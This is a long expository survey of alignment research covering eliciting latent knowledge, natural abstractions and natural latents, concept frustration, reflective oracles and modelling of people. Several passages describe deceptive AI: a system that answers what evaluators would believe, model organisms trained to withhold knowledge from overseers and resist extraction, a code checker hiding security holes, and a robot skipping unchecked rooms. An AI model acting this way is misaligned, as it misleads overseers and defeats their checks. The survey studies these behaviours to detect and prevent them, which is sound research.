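In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a large class of methods cannot guarantee an honest system. They represent the training environment as a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that Everitt and colleagues used to analyse reward tampering. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend on it directly.

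Suppose the AI has learned that warm, dry, windless days at one weather station usually bring fog. If asked how much sunshine there was on such a day, an honest system answers "none". A system that simulates the evaluators answers "sunny" if they would infer sunshine from the warm, dry weather. The two systems may have given the same answers to every question in training.

Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change to its environment. They prove that any training strategy that does not distinguish between robustly capable agents may produce a system that simulates the evaluators, even if every evaluation in training is correct. Better feedback alone therefore cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't rule out strategies that select a system by how it works inside, as ARC's penalties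 were meant to do.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each one is. After training, the developers ask the model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The method relies on the model extending the pattern beyond any evaluator in its training. The model might instead learn to simulate a very good human evaluator, who would still miss what no human can detect.

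Other methods don't need human labels for the hard questions. They look for signs of truth in the model's internal activity, or train on easy questions and test on hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods of both types on data with realistic flaws. All of them did worse when the data contained another prominent feature that a method could mistake for truth. They were also often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some misleading features but did not solve the problem.

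These results suggest that earlier tests on cleaner data were too optimistic. They are also relevant to the human simulator, because a method could easily detect "what a person would believe" instead of truth. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers to check against, so such a failure could go unnoticed.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, build deliberately flawed models for researchers to test their methods on. Each model withholds what it knows when it thinks its overseer doesn't know the answer, and otherwise complies. Finke and colleagues also train the models to resist attempts to extract this knowledge, while making sure the models retain it.

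Success on these models would be useful evidence about systems that hide information, such as a code checker that does not report security holes so that it can exploit them later. It would be weaker evidence about a human simulator, which may not be trying to hide anything and has learned to answer a different question. Such tests also require questions with known answers. Researchers can check whether a program has a security hole but have no comparable way to check a translation of "what my ancestors would want".

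## Whether human concepts carry over to an AI's model of the world

Translating a person's concepts into an AI's world-model would be much easier if the AI already used most of them. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, it will, because the structure of the world leads many kinds of mind to the same concepts. If this holds for the concepts that people's values refer to, solving the pointers problem largely means finding the variables in the AI's model that correspond to them.

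### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) and split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

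One of his examples is a sled on a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth treats abstraction as a feature of the world, separate from how minds are organised internally. It is therefore a substantive claim that evolution or training produces minds whose parts match the world's.

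Wentworth expects the things people care about to be natural abstractions, but these are only the inputs to human values. An AI could share our concepts of a child and of pain without knowing how people weigh one child's pain against another's.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions, since either could be true without the other. They add that convergence requires the shared abstractions to be roughly discrete. One mind might track a gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. If the weights could take any value, there would be infinitely many slightly different concepts and nothing to single one out. These slight differences would be a problem for a system that optimises hard, because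 by Goodhart's law a concept that nearly matches ours can diverge from it in extreme cases.

Chan and colleagues formally proved several results that Wentworth had stated informally, because readers could easily confuse his conjectures with his theorems. They also criticised gaps in the theory and its connection to alignment, and doubted that theoretical work was a good way to find out whether minds converge. Wentworth largely accepted that several key claims lacked theoretical support. In particular, he had assumed from his intuitions about physics that information that survives over long distances is always low-dimensional, and he conceded that it may not be.

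### When one agent's concept must appear in another's model

Wentworth and David Lorell give a more precise account in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

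The guarantee depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the two parts are independent once its value is known, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. It satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to work it out:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad\qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions.

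The main theorem is that any latent *M* that mediates determines any latent *R* that is redundant. Once the value of *M* is fixed, the two parts are independent, so *f*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) and *f*<sub>2</sub>(*X*<sub>2</sub>) are independent too. But both equal *R*, so they are always equal to each other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so *R* has just one possible value for each value of *M*.

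Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latent to mediate between the two parts, as a good explanation of them should. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two contain the same information.

They also prove that if Alice's latent mediates and the guarantee holds, her latent must be natural. Bob can use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent, because once he knows *X*<sub>1</sub> there is nothing left for the two parts to share. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> alone. Bob could equally use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

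The same argument shows a limit of the theorem, which guarantees that the information is present but not that anyone can find it or compute it efficiently. If Bob may use the raw data as his latent, a complete video recording counts as a model that "contains" Alice's concept, and translating it means doing all the work of recognising the concept in the video. For the AI in Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the theorem could imply that a direct translator exists, but training might still favour a human simulator if the translator were more complicated. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

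The theorem also holds approximately. Let ε<sub>med</sub> be the information, in bits, that the two parts still share when *M* is known, and ε<sub>red</sub> the uncertainty about *R* that remains after seeing either part. Then the uncertainty about *R* for someone who knows *M* is at most

$$H(R \mid M) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

With more than two parts the bound gets worse, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

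### A biased coin and a box of gas

Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the coin is close to fair, she can estimate its bias from either batch alone with a standard error of √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.016. Given the bias, the batches are independent.

The bias therefore mediates exactly but is only approximately redundant. Wentworth and Lorell also consider the median of a batch, which here just indicates whether most flips were heads. Carol will usually get the same median from both batches unless the bias is very close to one half. They calculate that someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that median.

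The median is nearly redundant, but it is a poor mediator. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and they still share most of it if Carol knows only that both came up mostly heads, because the bias could still be 0.6 or 0.9. The table compares four candidates for a natural latent, and an exact one would score zero in both columns.

| Candidate | Information the batches still share once it is known | Uncertainty about it after seeing only the second batch |
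|---|---|---|
| The coin's exact bias | 0 | Known to within about 0.016, never exactly |
| Share of heads in the first batch, to the nearest tenth | About 0.9 bits | About 0.5 bits |
| Median of the first batch | About 2.9 bits | 0.058 bits |
| Full record of the first batch | 0 | About 720 bits |

Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover, but the batches then share more information that the rounded bias doesn't capture. Even in this standard example, the best compromise in the table has errors of about half a bit to one bit, compared with the 3.9 bits of information that the batches share.

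Gas in a sealed box has the same structure as the coin example, with collisions between molecules taking the place of repeated flips. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell's annual account of their research, explains that each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' speeds. After a short time, an observer who started with even slight uncertainty can predict only what follows about the motion from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which the collisions leave unchanged.

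An observer can estimate the temperature, which corresponds to the energy when the other two quantities are fixed, from any moderately large chunk of the gas. Given the temperature, chunks that are not too close together are approximately independent. These two properties make temperature an approximate natural latent. The argument is about molecules and depends hardly at all on the observer's mind, so it applies equally to a human, an alien and a superintelligence.

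Which concepts are useful depends on what the observer wants to predict. Someone who wants to know where a molecule will be in the next instant needs its position and speed, not the temperature. The hypothesis covers predictions at a distance, and most human concepts seem to be used for such predictions.

### Friendship, consent and humour

Physical examples like these dominate the research. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although these concepts matter most for alignment. The essay proposes testing every new piece of the theory on a fixed set of examples, as programmers run the same tests after every change to their software. The first list ranges from balls, oranges and a dog named Fido to monogamy and consciousness, but omits verbs,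 adjectives and relations such as cause and time.

Friendship roughly meets the main theorem's requirement for a concept being translated, which is only that it be redundant. If the two parts are how two people treat each other this year and next year, someone who watched either year closely could usually tell whether they were friends. Friendship doesn't mediate between the years, because they have other things in common, such as a shared office, but the theorem doesn't require it to. So if an AI's latents explain everything the two years have in common, they must also contain nearly enough information to determine whether the people are friends.

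However, the choice of observations determines which concept the theorem applies to. A con man may behave like a perfect friend for both years. If the observations cover only his behaviour towards his victim, the redundant latent is "they act like friends", but if they also include his private messages, it may be real friendship. People who value friendship mean real friendship, which a system trained only on what the victim sees is not guaranteed to learn.

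Consent is a harder case. Suppose a surgeon asks a patient to consent to an operation, and the two parts are what the surgeon said and how the patient answered. Neither part is enough to establish consent, because the surgeon may have explained everything to a patient who then refused, or lied to a patient who then signed willingly. Consent depends on both parts together, so it is not redundant over them and the theorem doesn't apply. Two full records of the conversation would each reveal whether the patient consented, but using them as the parts assumes that someone has already put the relevant facts together.

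This problem also arises for non-moral concepts. One cannot tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, although one can from a large enough piece of the animal. Wentworth has said that he and Lorell are working on a condition weaker than requiring that the concept be identifiable from every part of the system, but stronger than requiring that it be identifiable from nearly the whole system.

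A reader commenting on *The Plan* argued that the concepts of love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans but much less so for AIs, because they depend on how human minds work. The reader added that the way people extend their values to new situations also seems to depend on human mental architecture.

The first part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because human minds are part of the world that the AI models. Suppose a comedian tells a joke to a large audience. The reaction of either half of the audience shows how funny such people find the joke. Once that is known, the two halves' reactions are almost independent, apart from the effect of laughter spreading between them. "Funny to people like these" is thus a natural latent in much the same way as the coin's bias. Learning it would help an AI predict audiences' reactions, even if nothing amuses the AI.

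The second part of the objection is stronger. A latent variable that predicts laughter covers existing jokes and audiences, but it doesn't settle whether a joke that works only on people with a particular brain implant is really funny. People would answer that by consulting their own sense of humour. Another reader replied that an AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to have our value concepts, but that this wouldn't make it easier to point at them.

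Whether a concept applies can also depend on the relationship between the parties. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* proposed adding honesty to the suite and gave the example of ant traps, which get ants to carry poison home as food. Few people would call the person who set the trap dishonest, perhaps because people don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. If honesty applies only between agents that communicate on roughly equal terms, a superintelligent AI could have exactly our concept of honesty and not apply it to its dealings with us.

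Another reader argued that approval is part of the meaning of "honesty". An ambush in wartime deceives the enemy, but people hesitate to call it dishonest because they don't always think it is wrong. On this view, an AI that learned everything about deception would still need to know which deceptions people condemn. It could learn that as a fact about people, but then it would be tracking their judgments, which can be mistaken when they don't know what happened.

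Colour raises the different question of whether a latent found in one object is the same as a latent found in another. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* begins by asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. Its theorem gives conditions under which a single latent is natural in several different settings, but it leaves the application to colour for later. The same question arises for friendship, since friendships between children, colleagues and pen pals look very different.

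### When the two agents' predictions differ slightly

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the two parts. Wentworth showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that nearly identical predictions do not always lead to nearly identical natural latents.

His example is a channel that carries a million bits. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is random and unrelated to the input if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2<sup>−50</sup>, or roughly one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

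For Alice, the message is a natural latent because both ends of the channel reveal it. For Bob, the two ends have essentially nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the channel and Bob's contains none. The two agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount of evidence needed to move either agent to the other's view.

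Several readers doubted that this was a flaw. They noted that a single well-designed experiment can overturn a theory of the brain, so a little evidence should sometimes change which concepts someone uses. One reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis and divide its confidence between them, instead of looking for one latent to cover the mixture.

That seems right for an agent considering both hypotheses, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for two agents who have settled on different ones. If a woman is sure that her dead ancestors watch over her and an AI is sure that they don't, the two are in roughly Alice and Bob's position. People and advanced AI systems also see very different evidence, and 50 bits is very little compared with what either receives in a day.

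Wentworth considers three repairs. The first is to measure the distance between the agents' predictions in some other way, since 50 bits may not count as close. The second is to require natural latents to be robust to updates. Latents constructed by redrawing each variable from its distribution given the others do better in the channel example. Alice's and Bob's versions still differ by about a million bits in what they contain, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the channel. He later proved a general bound for such latents, but called the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. The third repair is to assume that both agents look for latents in the environment's true distribution, which neither can observe completely.

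### Evidence from brains and trained networks

Wentworth originally planned to test the hypothesis by experiment. Researchers would simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate which information matters at a distance, and see whether that information was low-dimensional and matched human concepts. They would also train various networks in environments with known abstractions and check whether the networks learned them. Nobody had the tools for this when he proposed it, because the direct calculation is intractable.

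The existing evidence is less direct. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they had already narrowed down what a word could refer to. They also note that researchers have successfully merged separate neural networks, and cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues which suggests that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

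Chan and colleagues describe a more mixed record. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. The chess program AlphaZero also learned recognisably human chess concepts. However, a 2014 study of convergent learning found several features that appeared in one network but not in others. In 2019, researchers found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In a 2023 study, networks trained on small algebraic problems learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the training data in the same order.

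Animal brains also share some features and differ in others. Cells that respond to edges at a particular angle exist in flies, pigeons, turtles and monkeys, but only some species arrange these cells in pinwheel patterns. This could mean that brains converge more on what they represent than on how they represent it.

Convergence among current networks is also weaker evidence than it seems that minds in general would converge on human concepts. Most of these networks learn from photographs people took and text people wrote, so they may share human concepts because the data already contain them. Even when two networks are highly similar on average, they can represent a particular concept, such as consent, completely differently.

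Newer work looks for places where a machine's concepts conflict with ours. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a flat-earther who navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. For someone travelling along the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But on a round Earth, a traveller who goes down gets closer to both. Depth, a concept the flat-earther lacks, changes how the two distances relate.

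To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions that represent concepts inside a network. Let *Z*<sub>rl</sub> be the similarity between two human concepts *r* and *l*, and *S*<sub>rj</sub> and *S*<sub>lj</sub> their similarities to a machine feature *j*. The three are "frustrated" if

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \ne \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

The distance to each pole decreases as depth increases, so depth has a negative similarity to both distances, and the product of the two similarities is positive. One would therefore expect the two distances to rise and fall together, but in the flat-earther's experience one rises as the other falls.

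They simulated a task in which models judged from a signal whether a treasure lay within a certain distance. One model could use only the two known concepts, a second could use anything in the signal, and a third extracted features from the signal without human labels. They ran 50 simulations on a round Earth and 50 on a flat one, where depth doesn't affect the other distances. When they measured similarity by how much each direction mattered to the task, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth (*p* = 0.0054). With an ordinary geometric measure, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.118).

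The researchers planted the hidden concept in this simulation themselves, so the result shows that the measure can detect such a concept but not how often real systems have one. They also report finding frustration in real language and vision models. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model changed its representations of the other concepts and brought human and machine reasoning closer together.

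This matters for translation because an AI can have every concept a person has and still relate them in ways the person would not expect. It also suggests that ordinary similarity measures can miss the conflict, so studies that rely on them may overstate convergence.

### What the theory still lacks

*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, describes the field's broad aim as explaining how minds learn concepts and when one collection of concepts can be translated into another. It estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. It also lists a different theory of concepts, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, which Demski has written about.

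Wentworth and Lorell consider natural latents the first rigorous result to build on in this problem, and say that finding the next has been their main focus since 2025. They divide the remaining work into studying the world, to learn which properties of physical systems make certain abstractions fit them, and studying trained networks, to learn how patterns in the data end up inside them.

On the first part, they list four gaps:

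- Natural latents specify what information an abstraction contains, but not how a mind should represent it.
- They may indicate which variables appear in a high-level law, such as the gas law, but not what the law is.
- Nobody knows how to get efficiently from a high-level summary back to a realistic example of the details. Knowing a gas's temperature, for instance, doesn't tell us how to generate a plausible arrangement of molecules in one small region.
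- Nobody has explained why so many technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, take the form of boxes joined by lines, or proved that this form is general enough for all natural abstractions.

The first gap is the most serious for anyone trying to find "friendship" inside a network, because two networks could contain the same information in completely different forms. The second part of the work is meant to help with this, but Wentworth and Lorell describe it as much less developed. Ideally, they would learn how a network stores the structure of its environment without first knowing that structure, and could then read natural abstractions out of trained networks.

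One reader answered the question about diagrams by suggesting that people draw only the systems they can follow, because they can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. A molecular simulation correctly gives methanol's freezing point as −98°C, but nobody has an intuitive explanation of why it isn't −96°C, and nobody draws a diagram of the process because there would be far too many arrows. If the reader is right, the form of our abstractions partly reflects the limits of human minds, and an AI without those limits might find other abstractions more useful.

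## Modelling other agents who are modelling you

A machine that shares our concept of a person still has to predict what particular people will do. Their behaviour depends partly on what they expect the machine to do, and the machine's behaviour depends on what it predicts they will do.

Suppose a badly designed cleaning robot gains by skipping either the kitchen or the bathroom each day, and its owner has time to check only one of them. The robot wants to skip the room she won't check. If it predicts her by simulating all her reasoning, it has to simulate her simulating the robot, and so on without end. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the same regress in *The Princess Bride*, where a man tries to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned by guessing what the opponent thinks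 he will think.

Game theorists usually stop the regress by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Wyeth and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why players who learn from experience should play that way. If a player's opponent at rock, paper, scissors has mostly chosen rock, the player has a good reason to choose paper, although the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random.

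### The grain of truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed when learning leads to equilibrium in a repeated game. In their model, each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best reply to it. If every prior gives some probability to what the others actually do, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other and end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium. The condition resembles realizability, but here the world includes other learners.

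When two agents model each other, it is hard to ensure that each one's list of possible strategies includes the one the other actually uses. Suppose a robot lists the strategies its owner might use and works out its best reply. That reply may be missing from the owner's list of what the robot might do. She can add it, but this changes her beliefs and therefore her own best reply, which may now be missing from the robot's list. To avoid this, they need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

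Small sets can meet the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats forever, and each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round (possibly never reached) or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for good. This set contains a best reply to any mixture of its members, but it leaves out most of what a real opponent might do. The set of all possible strategies is too large for a useful prior.

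AIXI has this problem too. Since it cannot appear in its own hypotheses, neither can a second AIXI.

### How reflective oracles stop the regress

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about other programs, including ones that consult the same oracle. A program can ask whether program *T*, given input *x*, produces output α with a probability greater than *r*. Let *q*<sub>α</sub> be that probability. The oracle's chance of answering "yes" is

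$$O_\alpha(T, x, r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r < q_\alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } r > q_\alpha \end{cases}$$

and can be anything from 0 to 1 if *r* equals *q*<sub>α</sub>. If *T* might run forever without producing an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs, so that the total is always 1.

The oracle avoids contradiction because it can sometimes answer at random. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program will output "heads" with a probability above ½, then output "tails" if the answer is yes and "heads" if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. But if it answers yes half the time, the program outputs "heads" with a probability of exactly ½, which is the only case where the oracle may answer at random.

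The owner and the robot can use the oracle in the same way. Suppose she scores 1 if she checks the room it skipped, and otherwise the robot scores 1. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. Let *a* be the probability that she checks the kitchen and *b* the probability that the robot skips it. Her expected score is then *b* if she checks the kitchen and 1 − *b* if she checks the bathroom.

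To choose between two options, each player asks the oracle about a program that outputs "kitchen" with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[V(\text{kitchen}) - V(\text{bathroom}) + 1\right]$$

where *V* is the value of each option to that player. This is above ½ exactly when the kitchen is the better choice. It equals *b* for the owner and 1 − *a* for the robot.

If *b* were above ½, she would always check the kitchen, so the robot would always skip the bathroom and *b* would be 0. If *b* were below ½, she would always check the bathroom, so the robot would always skip the kitchen and *b* would be 1. Only *b* = ½ is consistent, and it requires *a* = ½. Each player only asks the oracle which option is better. At these values the two options are equally good, so the oracle can answer at random, and its answers supply the randomness in the players' choices.

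Wyeth and colleagues also study players who don't know each other's programs. They consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes every ordinary computable strategy. They prove that this set contains best replies to a suitable prior over it, which solves the grain of truth problem. In a repeated game where players see each other's actions and know their own payoffs, they eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing each option about half the time.

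Another theorem covers players who don't know the rules of the game, or even that other players exist. They need to explore more than an ordinary Bayesian, who may consider exploration too dangerous. They use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acting as if it were true for a while, and then picking again. Over time, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly a best reply approaches 1.

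Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published an earlier version of this work in 2016. The new version gives the first full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and its oracle handles any finite number of symbols instead of two.

### What the solution costs

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the oracle's answers. But the program cannot compute how close its latest guess is, and there is no limit on how long convergence may take. Agents that use such an oracle therefore need unlimited computation.

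An embedded agent never has that, because it is always smaller than its environment. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) add that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could on their measure of how well such an agent keeps adapting.

The theorems also depend on exact ties in value between a player's options. Foster and Young showed in 2001 that adding small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies almost always breaks the tie. Players then have no reason to randomise, so they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of strategies is countable, which rules out arbitrary random changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' expected values until they tie. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the theory less plausible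 as an account of how a real owner decides which room to check.

All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A machine that only has to predict a person does not need this assumption if her behaviour is computable. Her behaviour is then in the set whether or not she consults an oracle, so the machine's predictions can still converge. The shared oracle is needed for the stronger result that both the machine and the person approach equilibrium.

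### Predicting a universe that includes oneself

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google study an agent that does not separate itself from the world it predicts. Each of its hypotheses is a universe λ that generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions. After history *h*, the agent takes action *a* and updates the probability of each universe:

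$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here *w* is the probability of the universe, λ(*a* | *h*) is the probability that this universe assigns to the action, and ρ(*a* | *h*) is the average over all universes. Universes that assigned the action a higher probability than this average become more likely. Since a universe also contains other agents, the agent's own choice is evidence about what they will do.

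The agent uses evidential decision theory, so it chooses the action that would be the best news about the world. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. The two theories disagree when an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Under causal decision theory, the agent should defect, because defecting gets it 1 more point whatever the copy does. Under evidential decision theory, it should cooperate, because the copy will make the same choice and 2 points are better than 1.

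The agents don't have to know in advance that they are copies. Suppose two identical agents play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each starts with probability *c* that the other is a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from some prior. Let *m*<sub>k</sub> be the probability that a policy drawn from that prior defects in each of the first *k* rounds against an opponent who does the same. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

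$$\frac{c}{c + (1 - c)\,m_k}$$

With these payoffs, each agent cooperates once this probability exceeds ½. If *c* is 10%, *m*<sub>3</sub> is 1/8 and *m*<sub>4</sub> is 1/16, the probability is 47% after three rounds and 64% after four. Both agents therefore start cooperating in the fifth round and never defect again. But if a fifth of the policies in the prior always defect, agents that start with *c* at or below 1/6 will defect forever.

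The outcome thus depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple universes favours a high *c*, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that the kind of simplicity prior AIXI uses always creates some link between an agent's policy and its environment.

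They measure this link by comparing the prior probability of a universe with the product of the separate probabilities of its two parts, the policy π and the environment ν:

$$S = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

Suppose the policy and the environment each have probability 1/8, but the universe that combines them has probability 1/16 instead of 1/64. Then *S* is 2 bits, and the agent's total prediction error in that universe is at most 4 bits, compared with at most 6 for an agent that treats the two parts as independent. These are only upper limits, but the linked prior also predicts at least as well on average across the universes it considers.

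The main theorems assume that the agent gives some probability to the true universe, which includes the agent itself, and that it gives some probability to every possible history, so that it has a prediction for every action. Its predictions about itself and everyone else then converge to the truth. In repeated games, the agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best by its own beliefs and those beliefs match what actually happens. To meet the first assumption, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to this setting. As an alternative, they prove the existence of a predictor that can reason about universes whose agents use that same predictor.

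An agent can reasonably treat its own choices as evidence of another player's when that player is its copy, but doing so can also lead to the umbrella mistake that joint AIXI can make. A person is not a copy of her cleaning robot, but if the robot overestimated how similar they were, it would treat its own choices as evidence of hers.

### Choices that depend on what others would do

People often act on what someone else would do in a situation that never arises, as in Wentworth's example of threats that nobody carries out. This can mislead an observer about what people want.

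Suppose the owner watches her robot every day because she thinks it would skimp if she left. She loses 2 units of value by watching and would lose 10 if the house were badly cleaned, so watching is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of skimping is above 20%. In fact, the robot would clean just as well alone. If it assumes that she knows this, it may conclude that she enjoys watching. The hypothesis that she enjoys watching and the hypothesis that she is worried both correctly predict that she will watch every day.

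Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, there are beliefs about untried actions that make those policies a subjective equilibrium. For example, an agent that expects disaster if it ever changes its behaviour will never change, so nothing it observes contradicts this belief. The result holds for both dualistic and embedded agents, provided they can be wrong about the rewards of actions they haven't tried.

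Exploration could correct these beliefs. The owner could go out for a day and inspect the house when she gets back. But if the robot explores, it has to experiment on her, and some experiments may harm her or change what she wants.

### People who haven't worked out what follows from their beliefs

In Wentworth's case of the political view that reverses in half an hour, the person may hear an argument without learning any new facts.

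Suppose a voter opposes a road toll because she wants to protect poor people. A friend points out that the poorest people in her town don't drive and that the toll would pay for their buses. She knew both facts but had never connected them, and she now supports the toll. An ideal Bayesian would have taken the connection into account from the start. A system that models her as one would have to attribute her change of mind to new evidence or new values, although she wanted to protect poor people all along.

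Her uncertainty was logical. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are programs that run reasonably fast. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

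Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing statements at $0.70 and their negations at $0.50. A trader can sell one share of a statement and one of its negation for a total of $1.20, then pay out $1, because exactly one of them is true. The trader makes $0.20 every time, so the reasoner fails the criterion unless it corrects its prices. A trader can also profit from any pattern in mathematical truths that it can find quickly, so the reasoner has to learn such patterns, sometimes long before it can prove the statements involved.

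Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion and that its probabilities become consistent in the limit. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the criterion sets no deadline for correcting a particular mistake. An assistant therefore cannot use the criterion to predict when the voter will notice the connection between her beliefs. The criterion also doesn't specify which argument she will hear first, and an assistant that talks to her may be able to choose.

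### Inferring the values of ignorant and inconsistent people

Psychologists have built more practical models of how people understand each other. In Bayesian theory of mind, an observer assumes that people plan reasonably well given what they believe, then works backwards from their actions to their beliefs and desires:

$$P(\text{beliefs, desires} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{beliefs, desires})\; P(\text{beliefs, desires})$$

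Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested such a model in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). They showed people animations of a student looking for lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks, one hidden behind a building. In one animation, he walks past a Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers inferred that he most wanted Mexican food, the third kind sold on campus, and had hoped to find it round the corner. The model's estimates followed people's ratings closely, more so for his desires than for his beliefs.

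The student never reaches a Mexican truck, so a method based only on where he ate would miss his favourite food. The model infers his preference because it accounts for the possibility that he is wrong about what is round the corner.

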